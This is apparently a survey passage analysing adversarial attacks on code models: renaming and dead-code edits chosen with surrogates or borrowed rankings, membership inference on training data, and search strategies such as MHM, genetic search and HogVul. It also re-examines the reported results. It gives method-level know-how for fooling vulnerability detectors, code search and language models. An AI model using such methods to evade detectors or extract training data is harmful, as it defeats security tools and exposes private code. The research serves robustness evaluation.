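An attacker who can't get the victim's training code can rank edits with other code instead. The attacker might count names in public repositories, or train a surrogate model on that code and look for edits that mislead it. Such attacks often work, sometimes nearly as well as attacks that use the victim's own data or parameters. It is harder to tell why they work, because the models in most of the experiments on them differ in several ways.

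### Rankings from another Java dataset

STRATA renames a variable with subtokens that rank high by frequency in the victim's training code or by vector length in the victim model. Springer and colleagues also tried rankings from other datasets. They used three code2seq models trained on non-overlapping sets of 700,000, 4 million and 16 million Java examples, and attacked each model with the rankings from all three.

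To borrow a ranking, the attacker trains a code2seq model on any available Java code and chooses the cutoff n (the length of the list) that works best against that model. The attacker then doesn't need the victim queries that the original attack used to choose n.

These are the F1 scores out of 100 when the ranking comes from counts. Each attack repeats one subtoken five times, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

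| Victim's training set | Java-small counts (top 1,800) | Java-medium counts (top 3,000) | Java-large counts (top 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 23.5 | 24.8 | 27.9 |
| Java-medium | 38.1 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| Java-large | 39.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

And these are the scores when the ranking comes from the length, or norm, of the vectors in the model trained on each dataset:

| Victim's training set | Java-small norms (top 1,000) | Java-medium norms (top 3,000) | Java-large norms (top 6,000) |
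|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 21.4 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| Java-medium | 35.9 | 34.9 | 43.3 |
| Java-large | 37.3 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

Every model did worst against the ranking from its own training set, but sometimes by only a small margin. Against the Java-large model, arbitrary subtokens gave an F1 of 48.8. Relative to that baseline, an attacker with counts from Java-small got about 90 per cent of the benefit of using the model's own counts. The smallest gaps in the tables, 0.3 and 0.4 points, are no larger than the differences between repeated results for the same attack.

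Borrowed rankings weakened the attack more in the other direction, when Java-large data was used against the Java-small model. The model's F1 was 27.9 when the attacker ranked subtokens by counts from Java-large and 23.5 when the counts came from Java-small. With norms, the scores were 29.0 and 21.4. Arbitrary subtokens gave an F1 of 31.0, so an attacker using Java-large data kept only about 41 per cent of the benefit of counts and 21 per cent of the benefit of norms.

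This could be because a large dataset is a poor guide to a model trained on a small one, or because the length of the list changes along with the dataset. The Java-large list has 10,000 frequent subtokens, while a list of 1,800 worked best against the Java-small model. In both tables, the three largest losses occur where the borrowed list is longer than the victim's own.

List length alone could account for the loss. The Java-small model's F1 averages 23.5 for the top 1,800 subtokens and 31.0 for all 71,766, which implies about 31.2 for the rest. If the attacker extended Java-small's own list to 10,000 subtokens and the added ones were only as effective as the average of the rest, F1 would rise to about 29.8, above the 27.9 measured with the Java-large list. The added subtokens are probably more effective than that average, so length may not explain the whole loss. Repeating the attack with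 only the top 1,800 subtokens of the Java-large list would show how much of the loss comes from the data.

Springer and colleagues say that norm rankings transfer better than frequency rankings, but their tables only partly support this. Each method produced the stronger attack (the lower F1) in three of the six cross-dataset cells: norms when the ranking came from a smaller dataset than the victim's, and counts when it came from a larger one. Averaged over the six cells, norms were ahead by less than a point (34.5 against 35.2). Norms did better than counts with the victim's own data, but they lost more when moved to a new victim. Their F1 rose by 3.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for counts. Counting also takes much less computation, since the attacker doesn't have to train a model to rank the subtokens.

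Springer and colleagues conclude that STRATA works without any information about the victim's parameters or training data. In their cross-dataset experiments, however, every model was a code2seq model that predicted the names of Java methods, and all the test methods came from Java-small. The researchers also chose the cutoffs on those test methods. They attacked a fourth model, trained on Python, and lowered its F1 from 31.3 to 17.2, but they used counts from its own training set. An attacker would still have to know the victim's language and task, and also its architecture, since STRATA gained nothing from long vectors on a BiLSTM.

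### Finding edits on a surrogate for code search

More recent experiments change the architecture as well. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, the victims are search tools that turn a query and every code snippet into vectors and return the snippets closest to the query. The attacker renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet to bring it closer to the query. For each piece of a name, the attack picks the replacement t that maximises

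influence(t) + 0.1 × max over q of (e_q · e_t)

Influence is an estimate, based on the surrogate's gradient, of how much the replacement will raise the snippet's similarity to the query. The second term favours replacements whose vector e_t is close to the vector e_q of some word q in the query.

The researchers used two surrogates: CodeT5+, a small open model, and OASIS, an embedding model trained to cope with irrelevant code that shares keywords with the query. They tested the edits on both surrogates, the much larger open model Nomic-embed-code, and the closed model Voyage-code-3. The table gives the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 100, for 10,000 pairs of queries and Python snippets.

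| Victim | Edits found on CodeT5+ | Edits found on OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 23.2 |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 13.7 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 28.4 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 19.0 |

Similarity scales differ between models, so it makes more sense to compare the two figures in each row than the figures in a column. Edits found on CodeT5+ worked better against OASIS than edits found on OASIS itself. The same happened with 10,000 pairs in C++, where the rises were 13.1 and 9.2. A search on the victim's own parameters can therefore miss edits that a surrogate finds. This doesn't make knowing less an advantage, because an attacker with full access to OASIS could search on both models.

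A surrogate also saves queries. On 1,000 of the pairs, edits from CodeT5+ raised similarity on Voyage-code-3 by 28.0 with 1,000 queries. CodeAttack, an older attack that searches by querying the victim, raised it by 5.2 with 10.8 million. But the researchers had to adapt CodeAttack, which was designed for classification.

Much of the transfer came from using the query's own words. Removing the gradient from the attack reduced the average rise on Nomic-embed-code only from 39.3 to 35.4, while removing the term that favours those words reduced it to 22.7. An attacker can get most of the effect by choosing names that resemble the query, which requires no knowledge of anyone's training set. Transfer might be weaker against vulnerability detectors, which have no query to imitate.

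The attack also misled large language models. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a description and asked them to pick the matching function from a set of candidates. Replacing two irrelevant candidates with edited ones lowered accuracy on C++ from 92 per cent to 70 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 72 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The query term again mattered more than the gradient. Removing the query term from the attack brought GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on C++ back up to 85 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the gradient was removed.

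The attack transferred less fully in a harder test with 20 queries over a single collection of 500 snippets. The attacker edited 20 of the snippets, one for each query. Mean reciprocal rank fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, the surrogate, but by only 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code and 11.9 on OASIS.

A defence can also make attacks transfer poorly to a model without making the model robust. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+ to resist the attack while keeping its search quality. Edits found on the original CodeT5+ then raised similarity by 4.0, down from 39.9 before fine-tuning, and edits found on OASIS raised it by 4.4, down from 22.3. But edits found on the fine-tuned model raised it by 34.7. The original CodeT5+ was now a poor surrogate for the fine-tuned model, even though the two share an architecture and pre-training data. A tester who used only the original CodeT5+ and OASIS as surrogates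 would have thought the defence worked.

### From small classifiers to language models

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, looked for program edits using three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, and tried those edits on three larger models from 2023 and 2024, CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B. The programs came from an authorship dataset and the vulnerability dataset based on FFmpeg and QEMU.

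Their attack hides each position in a program in turn and measures how far the small model's vector for the program moves. It keeps the three positions with the most movement and inserts something harmless at each, such as dead code, an unused variable or a comment. It learns which insertions work best by trying them, favouring those that have done well so far. (One of the six kinds of insertion prints an empty string, which in Python adds a blank line to the program's output, so it doesn't strictly preserve behaviour.)

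The table gives the attack success rates that Li and Tang report for the larger models.

| Victim and dataset | CodeBERT as surrogate | CodeT5 as surrogate | UniXcoder as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, authorship | 16.8% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B, vulnerability | 57.7% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| StarCoder, authorship | 9.5% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| StarCoder, vulnerability | 5.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
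| StarCoder2-3B, authorship | 15.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| StarCoder2-3B, vulnerability | 23.4% | 25.7% | 15.8% |

These figures are weak evidence of transfer, because the larger models had a different task from the surrogates. Li and Tang showed each larger model the original and the edited program and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, not who wrote the program or whether it was vulnerable. An attack counted as a success if the model answered no. CodeLlama-7B may simply be bad at judging equivalence, and the results for the larger models don't include the same test with random insertions, which is needed to tell whether the surrogate helped.

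The highest figure makes this more likely. It came from UniXcoder on the vulnerability dataset, where its accuracy on unedited code was only 44 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on a balanced set with two answers. A surrogate that had learned so little about vulnerabilities seems unlikely to have found a weakness in what CodeLlama had learned about them.

Li and Tang suggest that attacks transfer best between similar architectures. They measured the distance between different models' vectors for the same programs and found that CodeT5 was much closer to CodeLlama (3.6) than CodeBERT was (21.8). Consistent with this, CodeT5 was the best surrogate for CodeLlama on authorship, but it was the worst of the three on the vulnerability dataset. The distance measure is also doubtful, because corresponding entries in the vectors of two separately trained models have no common meaning.

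Their experiments among the three small models are more informative, because the victim did the same task as the surrogates. On vulnerability detection, when the attack learned only from the victim which insertions to use, it succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time against CodeBERT, 41.7 per cent against CodeT5 and 20.6 per cent against UniXcoder. The rates were almost the same, at 12.5, 42.2 and 19.9 per cent, when it could also draw on successful attacks against the other two models. When the attack on CodeT5 used its full record of successes and failures against UniXcoder, the rate fell to 29.8 per cent, which suggests that a ranking from the wrong model can be worse than starting without one. Li and Tang report more benefit from other models on authorship.

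Sun and colleagues carried edits over from a surrogate to closed language models. Their results are better evidence of transfer to larger models, because the surrogate and the victims all did the same task, vulnerability detection.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

An attacker who wants the victim's own data first has to find out what it is. This can be easy, because developers often train code models on well-known public collections. In *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the examples of GitHub Copilot, whose model learned from public repositories, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which used both public and private code. They argue that an attacker can therefore plausibly have part of a victim's training data. Their main experiment sets that part at 20 per cent, which is an assumption and isn't based on measuring what attackers have.

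From there the attacker can try membership inference, which means working out whether a particular piece of code was in the training set. Their method, Gotcha, attacks models that complete code:

1. Train a surrogate on the known part of the victim's training data.
2. Run the surrogate on those files and on an equal number of files that neither model has seen.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the input, the surrogate's output and the correct continuation.
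4. Run the victim on a new file and give the classifier the victim's output instead of the surrogate's.

The victim was CodeGPT, a small completion model, fine-tuned on 12,934 Java files. Gotcha correctly identified 95 per cent of the training files and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. Its AUC was 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Older methods scored between 0.47 and 0.58.

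Those error rates come from a test in which half the files were training files. Suppose instead that an attacker collects 10,000 public files and the victim trained on 100 of them. At the same error rates, Gotcha would find 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 9 per cent of the files it flagged would be training files. Gotcha's accuracy also depends on how the victim produces its output. The AUC fell to 0.59 when CodeGPT drew each token at random from the most likely ones instead of searching for the most probable sequence.

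In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference on classifiers. They divided 22,000 labelled C and C++ functions into two halves, trained the victim on part of one half and a surrogate on part of the other, and used the surrogate to train the attack. The attacker could see the victim's logits (its raw scores for each class) and knew every function's true label, so it could compute the loss. The attack's AUC was above 0.98 for all three victim architectures when it used both logits and loss, but close to 0.5 when it used only the logits or only the model's confidence.

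If these results hold, the attack depends on the true labels, but the near-perfect scores need an independent check. Liao and colleagues report median losses of around 6, while a model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A loss of 6 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.25 per cent, which doesn't fit their description of the classifiers as highly accurate. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since both halves came from the same pool and 20,000 of the functions were synthetic.

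Even a perfect membership test can only sort code that the attacker already has, so it can't recover a private function the attacker has never seen. The annotator from the first section has the training set and doesn't need the test. The downloader can compute logits and could use the test to look for the detector's training functions among labelled public code. A stranger who sees only "vulnerable" or "clean" has no logits to use in the test.

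It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain by identifying the right files. In the STRATA experiments, replacing another dataset's counts with the victim's own lowered F1 by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and some of that drop probably came from the length of the list. An attacker who only wants to count names may do just as well with any large collection of similar code.

### An experiment to separate data from architecture

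A surrogate can resemble the victim because it learned from the same code or because it has the same design. In the STRATA tables, the data varies and the design stays fixed. Li and Tang's small models learned the same tasks from the same datasets but differ in both design and pre-training. An experiment has to vary data and design independently to separate their effects.

Gotcha's evaluation has a suitable structure, although it measures membership inference and not the effect of edits. Yang and colleagues combined six victims, five lengths of training, four surrogates and two shares of known data, for 240 experiments in all. These are the AUCs for the four surrogates:

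| Surrogate | What it shares with CodeGPT | 10% of data known | 20% of data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Architecture and pre-training data | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | Architecture | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 12-layer transformer | Part of the architecture | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | Neither | 0.77 | 0.81 |

More data improved the attack with three of the surrogates and weakened it with GPT-2. Across all experiments, the share of known data alone accounted for 0.7 per cent of the variation in how many training files the attack recognised. The choice of surrogate accounted for 43 per cent, and the interaction between the two for 54 per cent. The effect of extra data therefore depended almost entirely on the surrogate, and an experiment that varied one factor at a time would not have shown this.

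For edits, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Divide a large collection of Java projects into two training sets, A and B, of equal size, and a test set. Collect a third training set, C, of the same size from a different kind of code, such as student assignments.
2. Train two victims on A, a code2seq model and a transformer. Train both from scratch, because shared pre-training data would blur the comparison.
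3. Train a surrogate of each design on A, on B, on C, and on an equal mixture of A and B. Use different random starting values from the victims'.
4. Rank the same pool of names with each surrogate, keep the same number of names from every ranking, and attack both victims on the test set.
5. Repeat the attacks with rankings by counts from each training set, and with random names.

This takes ten models, or 30 if the researchers run everything three times to see how much the results vary by chance. Keeping every list the same length avoids the problem in the STRATA tables. The researchers should try several lengths, because a single length might happen to suit a particular dataset.

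With the design held fixed, the difference between rankings from A and B would measure how much it helps to have the victim's own data. The difference between B and C would show whether the attacker's code has to be similar to the victim's. Comparing the two surrogates trained on A would show the effect of architecture, since their data is identical. The rankings by counts involve no surrogate, so any difference among them would come from the data alone. If rankings from B worked as well as those from A throughout, keeping a training set secret would give its owner little protection against an attacker who can collect similar code.

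## Taking the top k edits or sampling among them

Whatever data attackers use to score the candidate edits, they must then choose which ones to try. This choice affects how often the attack works. It also affects how to interpret a published success rate, because some attacks get one try per program and others get thousands.

### Four selection rules

Most attacks use one of these rules or a mixture of them:

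- Single best edit: try only the candidate with the highest score.
- All of the top k: try the k candidates with the highest scores in turn, until one changes the victim's answer.
- Uniform draw from the top k: pick one of those k candidates at random, each with probability 1/k.
- Weighted draw: pick candidate c with probability s(c) / Σ s, where s(c) is its score and the sum runs over all the candidates.

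Suppose three edits fool 60, 30 and 10 per cent of programs, and the attacker's scores match these rates exactly.

| Rule | Tries per program | Programs fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Single best edit | 1 | 60% |
| All of the top three | Up to 3 | 60% to 100% |
| Uniform draw from the top three | 1 | 33% |
| Weighted draw | 1 | 46% |

Drawing edits in proportion to their scores fools the model 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46 per cent of the time. Squaring the scores before drawing raises this to 53 per cent, and higher powers bring it closer to 60 per cent, the rate for always using the best edit.

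STRATA, the renaming attack by Springer and colleagues, draws one subtoken per program uniformly at random from the top k in its ranking. Random sampling suits the ranking by frequency because some of the subtokens at the very top are poor choices. An attacker who always took the first subtoken would probably do little damage.

But a uniform draw also ignores differences within the list. When Springer and colleagues tried to force particular words that had long vectors into the model's prediction, the attack succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time for one word and 16.4 per cent for another. The differences could be smaller for an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

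GraphCodeAttack, which inserts code patterns mined from the victim's answers, is harder to classify. Nguyen and colleagues write that they "sample the pattern with the probability of changing model prediction", which describes a weighted draw, but the formula that follows takes only the pattern with the highest probability.

Their results don't show which rule they used. One pattern appeared in 98.7 per cent of successful attacks on the CodeBERT authorship model, which fits an attack that always takes the maximum. Sampling could also explain this, because the attack seems to have run for about ten steps, and a pattern with a one-in-three chance at each step would appear nearly as often. Under either rule, the attack keeps each pattern it adds and chooses the next from those still missing.

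Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HogVul*, mix the rules deliberately. Their attack on vulnerability detectors starts from a population of renamed copies of the program. Some copies take their new names from the top k by similarity to the originals, and the others draw names at random from the pool. The attack also rewrites structures such as loops, and it chooses which kind to rewrite by a weighted draw:

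P(a) = φ(a) / Σ φ

Here φ(a) is the number of times structure a occurs in the program, multiplied by 1.8 if the structure controls the order in which code runs. If a program has three `for` loops and five occurrences of one other structure that doesn't affect control flow, the attack picks the loops with probability 5.4/10.4, or 52 per cent. The attacker needs no data other than the program for this step.

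### One draw or any of k tries

Let F(c) be the set of programs that edit c fools, out of N programs in all. A uniform draw from k edits fools, on average,

(1/k) × Σ |F(c)| / N

Trying all k edits fools every program that at least one of them fools:

|F(c₁) ∪ F(c₂) ∪ … ∪ F(c_k)| / N

Suppose each of ten edits fools the model on 30 per cent of programs. Trying one edit at random then fools it on 30 per cent, whether or not the edits work on the same programs. Trying all ten fools it on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, if the edits succeed independently, but still only 30 per cent if they all work on the same programs. The ten scores are identical in both cases, so the attacker can't use them to tell whether the extra tries are worth making.

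The overlap also affects how often the attacker calls the victim model. An attacker who stops at the first success makes about 3.2 calls per program on average if the edits succeed independently. If they all succeed on the same programs, the average is 7.3, because the attacker tries all ten edits on the 70 per cent of programs where none succeeds.

The downloader from the first section can try every edit locally, so the right measure for that attacker is whether any of k tries succeeds. The annotator can try up to 100 edits a day on the online service. For a stranger who can submit only one program, the right measure is the success rate of a single try.

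### Choosing edits that fool different programs

If an attacker can try several edits, the k edits with the highest scores may not be the best set of k. For example, suppose that out of ten programs, edit A fools programs 1 to 5, B fools programs 1 to 4, and C fools programs 6 to 8. A and B have the highest scores, but together they fool only five programs because A already fools every program that B fools, while A and C together fool eight.

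A greedy coverage rule avoids this mistake. If S is the set of programs that the chosen edits already fool, the next edit is the one that adds the most new programs:

next edit = the c that maximises |F(c) \ S|

In the example, the rule picks A first and then C. This greedy rule doesn't always find the best set. Suppose X fools programs 1 to 5, Y fools 6 to 10, and Z fools 2 to 4 and 6 to 8. The rule starts with Z, which fools six programs, and adding either X or Y brings the total to eight, while X and Y together would have fooled all ten.

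However, a standard result from 1978 limits how much the greedy rule can lose. Suppose the best possible set of k edits fools B programs. If the greedy rule has fooled S programs so far, the edits in the best set can between them fool at least B − S of the programs it has missed, so at least one of those edits fools (B − S)/k of them. The greedy rule picks an edit at least that good, which means that every pick closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most

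(1 − 1/k)^k × B

This is always less than B/e. The greedy rule therefore fools at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) as many programs as the best set does. For two edits the guarantee is 75 per cent, and the greedy rule reached 80 per cent in the example with X, Y and Z.

To use this rule, the attacker must know which programs each edit fooled. Measuring every edit on every program provides this information, but an attacker with only token counts lacks it and can't apply the rule. Later choices are also less reliable because they rest on fewer programs. If the first few edits fool 80 per cent of 530 programs, only 106 remain for choosing the next edit, and a success rate measured on 106 programs has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The guarantee covers only the programs used for ranking, and the overlap between the sets of programs that the chosen edits fool may be different on new programs.

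### When sampling helps and when it hurts

Sampling can protect an attacker from errors in the scores. Suppose nine of the top ten edits each fool the model on 40 per cent of programs and the other fools it on 5 per cent. If the weak edit ranks first, always taking the top edit succeeds on 5 per cent of programs, while drawing uniformly from the ten succeeds on 36.5 per cent on average.

But noise alone doesn't make sampling better on average. If the weak edit is equally likely to be anywhere in the top ten, the single-best rule also averages 36.5 per cent, though its results vary more. Sampling has a higher average when the ranking tends to put weak edits at the top, as STRATA's ranking by frequency probably does.

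Sampling also helps when the top edits are redundant and the attacker has no record of which programs they fool. Suppose the top ten edits are close variants of one name and all fool the same 30 per cent of programs. Ten edits from further down the list might each fool only 20 per cent, but if their successes are independent, together they fool 89 per cent.

Finally, a random choice is harder for a defender to anticipate. Ordinary programs also use common names, so a model's owner can't reject every program that contains them, but could train the model to ignore the 1,000 highest-ranked names. An attacker who always tries the top ten would then fail, while one who draws at random from the top 10,000 would pick a name outside the defended 1,000 nine times out of ten.

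Sampling hurts an attacker who has reliable scores and few tries. If the best edit succeeds on 60 per cent of programs and the top 100 average 30 per cent, picking one of those 100 uniformly at random halves the expected success rate. INSEC, which attacks code completion, keeps the best 20 comments in each round but uses only the best one in the end.

Experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues give some idea of how much a good score helps an attack. One of their attacks made a single edit and used the gradient to choose the new name or string, while another made five edits and filled them in at random. On ordinary code2seq models, the single edit did more damage on three of the four datasets. On a Java dataset from CodeSearchNet, for example, it lowered F1 to 19.6, while the five random edits lowered it to 22.0. But on models that read code as a sequence, the five random edits did more damage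 on three of the four datasets, so choosing an edit well doesn't always make up for making fewer edits.

### How MHM draws names

MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, takes a random walk through versions of the program. It proposes a new name for a variable, asks the victim for its confidence in the correct label, and then decides whether to keep the change. Let c be the current program, c′ the program with the new name, and M(c)[y] the confidence in the correct label y. In its basic form, with names drawn uniformly, the rule accepts the change with probability

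min(1, (1 − M(c′)[y]) / (1 − M(c)[y]))

If the victim is 80 per cent confident in the correct label, a name that lowers this to 70 per cent gives a ratio of 0.3/0.2, which is above 1, so MHM always accepts it. A name that raises the confidence to 90 per cent gives 0.1/0.2, so MHM accepts it half the time. If the new version changes the victim's answer, the attack has succeeded and stops.

Accepting some harmful steps lets the attack escape from dead ends. Two new names may fool the victim together even though each one alone makes it more confident, and a greedy search could miss that pair. But the rule becomes less selective as the attack gets closer to success. When the victim's confidence is 55 per cent, the rule has an 89 per cent chance of accepting a name that raises it to 60 per cent.

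Over a long enough run, a walk of this kind visits each version of the program in proportion to 1 − M(c)[y]. MHM therefore approximates a weighted draw from a huge number of name combinations without scoring them all. But Du and colleagues cap its runs at a short length, so it may stop long before it reaches those proportions. Like ALERT, MHM needs probabilities from the victim, so it wouldn't work for the annotator.

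### Ten sequences out of 32,768

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also sampled whole sequences of edits. Their eight kinds of edit give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five. They drew ten of these at random, used the gradient to choose the names and strings to fill in, and kept the sequence that caused the largest loss on each program.

Trying all 32,768 sequences would have taken too long. Preparing and evaluating ten sequences took about 190 minutes for a code2seq model and 20,000 test programs. At that rate, the full set would take about 430 days for one model and one dataset.

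The chance that ten uniform draws include at least one of the best 1 per cent of sequences for a given program is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

An attacker would need 299 draws to raise this to 95 per cent. The researchers checked the effect of more draws on one robustly trained model, which had an F1 score of 37.8 on unedited code. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Sequences drawn | F1 under attack | Chance of drawing one of the best 1% |
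|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 28.5 | 18.2% |
| 30 | 27.9 | 26.0% |
| 40 | 27.6 | 33.1% |
| 50 | 27.4 | 39.5% |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the attack saturates quickly, and they use ten draws in their main results. The second ten draws lowered F1 by a further 1.2 points, and the last ten by 0.2. But 50 draws lowered F1 by 10.4 points in total, compared with 8.1 for ten draws, so the main results understate the attack's effect on this model by at least a fifth.

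A flat curve is also only weak evidence that no sequence is much worse. If one sequence in 1,000 did exceptional damage to a program, 50 draws would include one less than 5 per cent of the time. But many sequences contain the same edits in a different order. Ignoring order leaves only 792 combinations, so the sequences may vary less in their effect than their number suggests. A greedy search that built the sequence one edit at a time would be a useful check. It would test at most 40 partial sequences per program and might find damaging combinations that random draws miss.

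### Comparing search methods on the same names

Published attacks usually differ in both the replacement variable names they try and the method they use to search among them. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated these two factors by running seven search methods on three pools of names. The attacked models were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, all released in 2020 or 2021. The four tasks were vulnerability detection, clone detection, authorship attribution and code classification, which means identifying which programming problem a program solves.

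The first pool contained random strings. For the second, a language model proposed names and the researchers kept the 30 closest to the original name. For the third, they kept the 90 names that least changed the model's vector for the whole program.

Greedy search, the genetic algorithm, RNNS and MHM work broadly as in the original attacks. Beam search is a greedy search that keeps the best two versions at each step instead of one. PWVS recalculates the variables' importance after each change. CodeAttack is a greedy search with limits on how far the program may change. The tests also included a baseline that picked names at random.

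The table gives the average attack success rate over all models and tasks, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Search | Random strings | Closest names | Names that change the program's vector least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.2% (824) | not run | not run |
| Greedy | 45.7% (6,112) | 45.1% (24,916) | 51.0% (34,353) |
| RNNS | 45.6% (6,409) | 45.8% (26,303) | 51.7% (36,165) |
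| PWVS | 46.2% (12,646) | 46.1% (31,404) | 51.8% (41,269) |
| Beam | 47.1% (10,266) | 46.1% (43,919) | 52.3% (59,392) |
| CodeAttack | 23.6% (16,501) | 46.0% (134,595) | 50.4% (185,481) |
| MHM | 45.6% (73,960) | 38.0% (177,469) | 37.2% (170,667) |
| Genetic | 53.2% (128,656) | 49.3% (155,205) | 53.5% (151,979) |

The call counts are useful only for comparisons within the table. The settings Du and colleagues used for MHM allow about 3,000 calls per program, so Wen and colleagues must have counted calls differently or let the attack run much longer.

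The first column gives the best comparison between random choice and the other searches, because all of them use random strings there. Greedy search had a success rate 19.5 points higher than random choice but made more than seven times as many calls. Giving random choice the same number of calls would show how much of the gap comes from guidance. The genetic algorithm gained another 7.5 points over greedy search and needed 21 times as many calls. Beam search, which keeps two versions instead of one, gained about a point with roughly 70 per cent more calls.

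MHM matched greedy search on random strings but made 12 times as many calls, and it did clearly worse on the other two pools. Its random walk may benefit from a wide variety of names. However, three developers flagged at least 97 per cent of the programs with random strings as unnatural, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the closest names and 21 to 35 per cent for the third pool.

Wen and colleagues credit the third pool's higher success rates to its way of measuring similarity. But that pool also had three times as many names as the second, and a larger pool gives any search more to choose from. A fairer test would cut both pools to 30 names.

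The order in which an attack works through the variables made little difference to its success rate. The abstract mentions six ways to rank positions, but the results cover only five, all tested with beam search. On the closest names, the best ranking succeeded 47.4 per cent of the time and a random order 45.9 per cent. The best ranking replaced each variable with a set of test names and repeated this after every change, which took 161,526 calls, compared with 51,365 for the random order. In tests by Du and colleagues, renaming variables inside `for` and `if` statements worked best, and an attack that ranked variables by the statements they appear in beat ALERT with fewer calls.

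Wen and colleagues also ran pairs of searches on the same programs, which gives some evidence of how much the searches' successes overlap. On the third pool, the genetic algorithm and RNNS together succeeded 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 and 51.7 per cent separately. The combined rate would have been about 72 per cent if the two had succeeded independently on each task, and near 54 per cent if their successes had overlapped completely. The researchers recommend this pair but report no call counts for the combinations.

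The overlap depends heavily on the task. Adding MHM, a sampling method, to beam search on the closest names raised the success rate on vulnerability detection from 62.2 to 81.6 per cent, close to the 86 per cent expected if the two attacks succeeded independently. It added only about one point each on authorship and code classification. Wen and colleagues say that MHM finds more unique cases than the other searches, but these results support that mainly for vulnerability detection, where MHM was a valuable second attack despite an unremarkable success rate of its own.

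### Guided search against random insertion

Yang and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT and with DIP, an attack that inserts randomly sampled pieces of dead code. HogVul uses particle swarm optimisation, which changes many versions of a program step by step, moving each towards its own best result so far and the best result across all of them. When this stops lowering the victim model's confidence, HogVul switches between renaming and restructuring.

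The victims were again CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, now as vulnerability detectors. These are the average success rates over the three models:

| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (FFmpeg and QEMU) | 79.6% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| DiverseVul | 50.3% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
| BigVul | 53.4% | 65.3% | 83.4% |
| All three | 61.1% | 62.2% | 87.5% |

HogVul beat both other attacks for every model on every dataset. Its average lead over DIP is 25.3 points. The text gives 25.72, probably because two digits were swapped.

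HogVul's lead doesn't show how much guidance helps, because HogVul can both rename variables and restructure code, while ALERT only renames and DIP only inserts dead code. Comparing ALERT with DIP doesn't show this either. ALERT searches with the victim model's feedback, yet DIP's random insertion did better in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Inserting code may be a stronger edit than renaming on those datasets. DIP also isn't entirely random, since it uses CodeBERT to decide where to insert code.

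The main text also doesn't give the number of calls. Yang and colleagues report the success rate divided by the number of calls, and HogVul had the highest value in six of the nine cases. That ratio can favour an attack that makes few calls but rarely works. An attack that succeeds 10 per cent of the time with ten calls scores 1 percentage point per call, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with 1,000 calls scores 0.09. To measure what the guided search adds, the researchers could compare it with random draws from HogVul's pool of edits, giving both methods the same number of calls.

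## What a robustness evaluation should state about access

Published attacks on code models are hard to compare because the papers often omit details about the attacker, such as how many calls went into preparation or which programs the tester used to choose a setting. Papers could report these details in a short form. Each entry would prevent a specific wrong conclusion that readers could draw without it.

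### The entries and the mistakes they prevent

The form should start with the source, split and size of the ranking data. Without them, readers may credit an attack's method with success that came from the victim's own training code, or think that anyone could carry out an attack that only an insider could. The tester should state how much of the data overlaps with the victim's as a percentage, rather than just answering yes or no. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes SCAD, a transfer attack on models that identify a program's author. Its developers varied the overlap between the surrogate's training data and the victim's, and the attack worked best at 90 per cent, not 100.

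An evaluation should also state whether the attacker used labels, and which ones. Labelling ranking data can take expert work, so readers may underestimate the effort behind an attack if the labels aren't reported. Needing the correct label of the program under attack is less of an obstacle. DAMP and ALERT both use it, but their success rates count only programs that the victim handles correctly, so the victim's own answer supplies the label. Choosing STRATA's cutoff by F1, however, requires the real names of the methods.

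The tester should also state which of the model's outputs the attacker saw. Otherwise, the model's owner might hide the probabilities to stop an attack that doesn't use them, or assume that a service returning only labels is as exposed as one returning probabilities.

Queries need two numbers, one for preparation and one for each attack. If an attacker spends P calls on a ranking and uses it on N programs, with q further calls for each, the average cost per program is

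P/N + q

For GraphCodeAttack's vulnerability detection test, P/N is only about 13 calls. But an attacker with a single program to disguise must make all 21,854 preparation calls before the attack begins, which would take the annotator from the first section 219 days. A paper that reported only q would make the attack look equally practical in both cases.

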